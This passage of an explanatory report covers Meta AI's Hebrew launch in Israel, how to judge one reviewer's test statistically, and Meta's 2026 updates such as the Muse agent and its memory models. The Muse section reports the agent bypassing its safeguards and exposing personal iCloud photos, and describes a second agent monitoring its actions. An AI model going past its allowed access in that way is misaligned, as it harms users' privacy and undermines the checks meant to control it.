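Globerman admits to not being neutral and acknowledges that some readers see a "hater", mainly of Meta. Much of the column concerns Meta's general conduct, including a project, exposed in late June, in which hundreds of Meta contractors posed as minors, fed rival chatbots material about suicide, drugs, eating disorders and sex, and recorded the replies. Meta defended this as routine safety benchmarking. The episode may affect trust in Meta, but it has no bearing on how well Meta AI answers questions in Hebrew.

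In the same column, Globerman recommended ChatGPT's upgraded voice assistant as pleasant, fluent and smarter than before, and told readers to try it in Hebrew too. This is one person's impression, again without tasks or results, but it shows that OpenAI was improving its product for Hebrew speakers in the same weeks that Meta was trying to win them over.

Globerman's complaints would fit under "several obstacles", and Trabelsi may have shared them. There is no evidence either way.

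### Which version Trabelsi tested

Between the launch and the article, Meta announced a new image model on 7 July and Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Trabelsi could have tried the assistant on any day from 30 June. The web address of the article's picture contains a timestamp from 16 July, so Globes was probably preparing the article by then, but the test could have been earlier.

Which model Trabelsi tested depends on the app as much as on the date. Meta did not mention WhatsApp when it announced version 1.1, and the original Muse Spark had begun to reach WhatsApp only 34 days after Meta announced it. If version 1.1 took equally long, it would have reached WhatsApp around 12 August, and anyone who tested the assistant there in mid-July would have had the older model.

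A model update affects some kinds of fault much more than others. A better model may stop giving made-up opening hours for a restaurant, but it will not add a button for deleting the assistant. Without knowing what the obstacles were, it is impossible to tell how many an update could have removed.

A reviewer might not have noticed the update anyway. If a journalist asked each version ten questions as hard as those in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, the old version would give four wrong answers on average and the new one about two. Roughly a quarter of the time, the old version would do at least as well as the new one by luck.

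### What a test by one reviewer can show

One clear failure is enough to show that a fault can occur. If a reviewer asks for a recipe without nuts, gets one with almonds, and publishes the exact request and answer, this shows that the assistant can make that mistake, however many other recipes it gets right.

How often it happens is a different matter. The software chooses partly at random among likely tokens, so the same request can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

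| How often the fault occurs | Seen in 1 attempt | In 5 | In 10 | In 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

A short test will therefore catch common faults but miss most of the rare ones. A mistake in one answer out of 100 could still affect many people in an app that nearly all Israelis use.

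Estimating the true failure rate from a test result is just as uncertain. If two tasks out of ten fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (95% confidence interval). With 20 failures out of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%.

Even 100 tasks would not be enough if one journalist chose them all. Reporters pick tasks that will interest readers, and a strange failure is more interesting than another decent recipe. Published tests therefore probably make the assistant look worse than it is in ordinary use, although a reporter who asks only easy questions could make it look better. Meta also says it personalises answers, so two accounts may get different replies to the same question.

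It can be hard to classify a failure. In an invented example, a user in Haifa asks in Hebrew which pharmacy is open on מוצאי שבת, the evening after the Sabbath ends, and Meta AI names one that is closed. If it found an old listing, the wrong answer came from bad data. If it took the phrase to mean Saturday in general and looked up the daytime hours, the problem is its Hebrew. If it had no access to current information and guessed, a feature is missing.

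The user can narrow down the cause by asking again with an exact date and time, such as 18 July at 21:00. If the answer is correct over several attempts, the Hebrew phrase was probably the problem. If the assistant still names the closed pharmacy, the source is the more likely cause. The user would have to phone the pharmacies to check which answer is right.

They would also have to ask ChatGPT and Gemini both questions on the same evening. If Gemini also recommends the closed pharmacy, Meta AI's mistake gives the user no reason to switch.

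## Updates from July to December 2026 and which reached Israel

Meta announced at least seven updates to its AI products between late July and early November 2026, but there is no firm confirmation that any reached Israel. The most likely to have done so is the 6 November model update, which went to Meta AI users in general. Two others were initially open only to people in the United States.

| Date | Update | Where Meta offered it | In Israel? |
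|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Recurring tasks and morning briefings | Selected markets, in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai | Unclear |
| 19 August | Mac app and Google Workspace connection | Countries unclear | Unclear |
| 8 September | Muse, an agent that acts for the user | United States | Not at launch |
| 12 October | Two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Developer tools, with paying Muse users to follow | Apparently not at launch |
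| 4 November | Separate Meta AI chats in WhatsApp | Some Android testers | Unclear |
| 6 November | Models trained with the help of Muse Wonder | Users of Muse and Meta AI | Probably |
| 6 November | Voice calls with Muse | United States | Not at launch |

Hebrew support is uncertain for every feature on the list. Meta AI already chats in Hebrew, so its new features may well accept Hebrew requests. But Meta has released some features in English first, such as Writing Help in WhatsApp.

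### Recurring tasks and morning briefings

Six days after Globes published its test, Meta enabled the assistant to repeat some tasks without being asked each time. It could prepare a morning briefing from the user's calendar, draw up a weekly meal plan or report on trends, according to *Meta is upgrading its AI assistant to automate recurring tasks* (Tolomia, 2026).

A chatbot normally does nothing until someone writes to it. For a recurring task, the service has to store the request with a schedule and run the model again at the right time. Someone in Beersheba could ask on Thursday for a briefing every Sunday, when the Israeli working week begins. On Sunday morning the software would fetch that day's appointments from the calendar and the model would briefly summarize them, so the briefing would omit any appointment that wasn't in the calendar.

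Users have to let the assistant read their calendar for this, but not for a meal plan. They can also adjust how much the assistant does on their behalf.

It is unclear whether Israel was among the first markets. Even if it was, Israelis who used the assistant only in WhatsApp would have had to wait, because Meta began with the app and the website and planned to add WhatsApp later.

### The Mac app and Google Workspace

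On 19 August, Meta introduced a Meta AI app for Mac. Users can link it to Google Workspace, which Google sells to organisations, so that the assistant can draw on their business email, calendars and documents. The mobile app and the website got the same features, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI*.

Meta designed the new tools mainly for influencers and small businesses that promote themselves on its networks. In one of Meta's sample requests, a user asks which Instagram posts worked best over the past month and what to do differently, then adds, "Send me a report every Monday." The request combines account data with a recurring task like those Meta introduced in July.

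Axios pointed out that Meta's privacy policy lets it use data from business Google accounts to train AI and target ads. This appears to conflict with Google's restrictions on apps that read Gmail. A work account may also contain far more information about other people than a personal one. For example, a shop owner in Netanya who connected the shop's inbox would give Meta AI access to emails from hundreds of customers.

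Axios did not name any countries. Kahan had listed Gmail and Outlook connectors among the Israeli launch's features, so Meta evidently intended to let Israelis link their email, but this does not show whether they could link a Workspace account.

### Muse, an agent that sends emails and makes payments

On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, an agent, which is a program that takes actions for the user as well as answering questions. It is a separate product from Meta AI, although both run on models also called Muse. It can send emails, sell a car or book a trip, according to *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

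Selling a car with it might go like this:

1. The user connects the apps Muse will need, such as email and a calendar. Muse can also connect to payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps. The user can withdraw access at any time.
2. The user says which car they want to sell and for how much.
3. Muse writes the advertisement and answers buyers. It works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, so it can carry on while the user is asleep.
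4. A second agent monitors what Muse plans to do. In certain cases it makes Muse ask for permission first, perhaps before accepting an offer.
5. If the user agrees, Muse confirms the sale with the buyer and puts the handover in the calendar.

The phrase "in certain cases" means that users who connect their email cannot assume Muse will check with them before every message it sends.

Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the extra work had brought Muse up to "the minimum bar" for a release. Employees were still reporting serious faults that week. One found that Muse had bypassed its safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. A second had asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the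 page after about 15 minutes. Another employee, however, was so pleased with its help on a honeymoon in Indonesia that they called it "the third participant".

Muse was at first available only in the United States, through its own app or WhatsApp, though Israeli news coverage could easily have suggested otherwise. Maariv's *כולם מורידים את מיוז* ("Everyone is downloading Muse") reported that the agent had dominated the app stores, but also that Amazon had blocked it and that people worried about their personal data. A Ynet headline from around the same time said that "Meta's new hit", probably Muse, had overtaken ChatGPT before a serious security hole became known.

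Muse users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. Meta also promised an encrypted version by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether the company has released one. As of early November, Meta was still adding features for Americans first. Ian Langerman (2026) reported on the Israeli site Gadgety that people in the United States could now call Muse, interrupt it mid-sentence and watch an animated face respond (*מטא משיקה את Muse Voice עם שיחה קולית ואוואטרים מונפשים*, "Meta launches Muse Voice with voice conversation and animated avatars"). Meta planned to bring the calls to its glasses and to Muse Charm, a smart pendant.

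### The October models and their memory

Meta announced Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Both are models for agents, and Meta built them around two abilities it calls Active Memory and Active Focus.

Active Memory carries information about the user between conversations and retrieves it when relevant. Assistants with memory typically save short notes, search them when a new request arrives, and add the useful ones to the text the model reads. The hard part is recognizing when an old note is relevant. If someone mentions in October that they keep kosher and sends a photograph of their fridge in December, the assistant should find that note and not suggest chicken baked with cheese, even though the new request doesn't mention religion.

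Active Focus is for long tasks, which Meta says can run for hours or even days. The model tries another approach when the first one fails, and is supposed to stop for approval before important steps. Daniela Ginzburg's Ynet article *הדביק את הפער* ("Closed the gap", 2026) gives the example of booking a holiday. The agent compares flights and hotels using preferences it learned earlier, looks for an alternative if something is unavailable, and asks before buying anything.

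Meta also claims that Wonder Full performs unusually well on unfamiliar tasks. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares it with Muse Spark 1.3 on two sets of tasks, one like those Meta's researchers had concentrated on late in training and one unlike them. Wonder Full scored higher on the unfamiliar set than its score on the familiar set and the older model's results would predict. The researchers compared kinds of task, not languages, so the result does not establish whether the model does similarly well in Hebrew, which is probably a small part of the training data. The comparison shows that Meta had moved on from version 1.1 by October, but it is unclear which version Israelis had by then.

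Few ordinary users got the new models straight away. Muse Wonder was available to developers and in Meta's programming tool, Muse Code, while Wonder Full was only for Muse Code subscribers. Muse itself was to follow, starting with paying users, as Keverenge (2026) also reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*. The next day, Walla asked in the summary of *צוקרברג חוזר למרוץ* (2026) ("Zuckerberg returns to the race") when the models would reach Israel, which suggests they had not yet arrived.

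### The November update to Meta AI

Free users got some of the benefit 25 days later. On 6 November, Meta gave users of both Muse and Meta AI specialised versions of its existing models that it had trained with the help of Muse Wonder, according to Yang (2026) in *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* ("Meta launches specialised versions of existing models trained with Muse Wonder"), on the Chinese news site DoNews. Yang mentioned no excluded countries. Israelis had been using Meta AI for four months by then, so they probably got the update too, unless Meta introduced it gradually or held it back for some languages.

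Meta reported that the new models forgot information needed for a task 2.4 times less often. A model that used to forget something in 24 tasks out of 100 would now do so in 10. Meta also reported that the models completed 67% more everyday tasks when something unexpected happened. It is hard to tell how good they now are without the starting figure, because the increase could be from 30 tasks in 100 to 50, or from 3 to 5. Both results are for Muse. Meta AI uses the same kind of memory, but its improvement may be larger or smaller, and a test of memory in English would reveal little about Hebrew.

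Users do not appear to need to grant any new permission for this, and they can still delete what the assistant remembers.

### Separate chats in WhatsApp

On 4 November, Langerman (2026) reported in *וואטסאפ בוחנת שיחות נפרדות עם Meta AI ברשימת הצ'אטים* ("WhatsApp tests separate chats with Meta AI in the chat list") that a test version of WhatsApp for Android lets people keep several conversations with Meta AI in their main chat list. A user could have one chat for work and another for planning a wedding, each with its own name and picture. WhatsApp marks these chats with the Meta AI logo to distinguish them from chats with people. Previously, the topics were threads inside a single chat, and users had to open a menu to switch between them.

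Each chat keeps its own context, so a wedding budget discussed in one chat should not appear in an answer about work in another. It is unclear how this fits with the memory update released two days later, which was meant to carry information between conversations.

The feature requires no access to other accounts. Users had to install the test version, 2.26.44.6, from Google Play, and only some of those who did received the feature. Israelis can join WhatsApp's test programme when it has places, so a few may have had the feature in November. There was no date for a general release. Chat names can presumably be in Hebrew, as group names can.

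### What the paid plans offer

Meta planned to test the Meta One AI plans first in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, according to Ynet News' *Meta launches premium subscriptions for WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook*. Subscribers can make more pictures and videos with Meta AI. The company also sells cheaper plans, mostly unrelated to AI, for its individual apps.

| Plan | Monthly price | What it adds |
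|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | 20 more pinned chats, among other things |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 each | Stories that stay up longer, among other things |
| Meta One Plus | $7.99 | More pictures and videos with Meta AI |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | More pictures and videos with Meta AI |
| Muse | $20 or $100 | Heavier use of the agent |

Premium costs almost the same as the cheaper Muse plan. They may be the same subscription under two names, but this is only a guess from the price.

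Meta was already describing Meta One as a gradual rollout in the week of the Israeli launch, so it may soon have expanded beyond the trial countries. It is unclear whether Israelis can subscribe, and there is no sign that the plans reduced what the free assistant offers in Israel. Checking this would require comparing the number of pictures a free user could make in July with the limit now. It is more likely that free users get better models later than paying users. Muse Wonder went to paying users first, although free users waited less than a month for models trained with its help.

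### Whether Meta fixed the problems from July

The details of the obstacles in Trabelsi's test are unknown, so there is no way to tell whether Meta has removed them. It is also unclear whether anyone has repeated the test.

The complaints in Dror Globerman's column on mako are easier to check, because Globerman named them:

| Complaint in July | What happened later | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot delete Meta AI from the apps | The WhatsApp test version lets them delete old AI chats and move the AI tab off the main screen, but that does not remove the assistant | Apparently remained |
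| Meta wants access to accounts at other companies | Meta added Google Workspace to Meta AI and many more kinds of app to Muse | Remained, and grew |
| Meta may train its image model on pictures from public accounts | No change known | Unclear |

Meta would probably not call the second one a fault, because connections to other accounts make an agent useful and people choose which ones to allow. But anyone who shared Globerman's objection in July had more reason for it by September.

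Meta did start to fill one gap from the launch with its July rollout to WhatsApp Web.

Reviews of Muse are of little help here because it is a different product. Keverenge wrote that Android Authority had found the agent "surprisingly useful in practice".

### How many Israelis use it

It is unclear how many Israelis have used Meta AI since June. The large numbers in the Israeli press that autumn were for Muse. In *מטא מציגה עוזר אישי* ("Meta presents a personal assistant"), published in Globes on 23 September, Assaf Gilad (2026) reported that Muse had been downloaded millions of times and that experts doubted it would make money soon. Meta had opened Muse two weeks earlier, and only to Americans, so few of those downloads can have come from Israel.

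Downloads would be a poor measure of Meta AI use in Israel, since people can use it in WhatsApp without downloading anything. A survey would be better, and the Israel Internet Association could provide one in 2027 if it asks about Meta AI.
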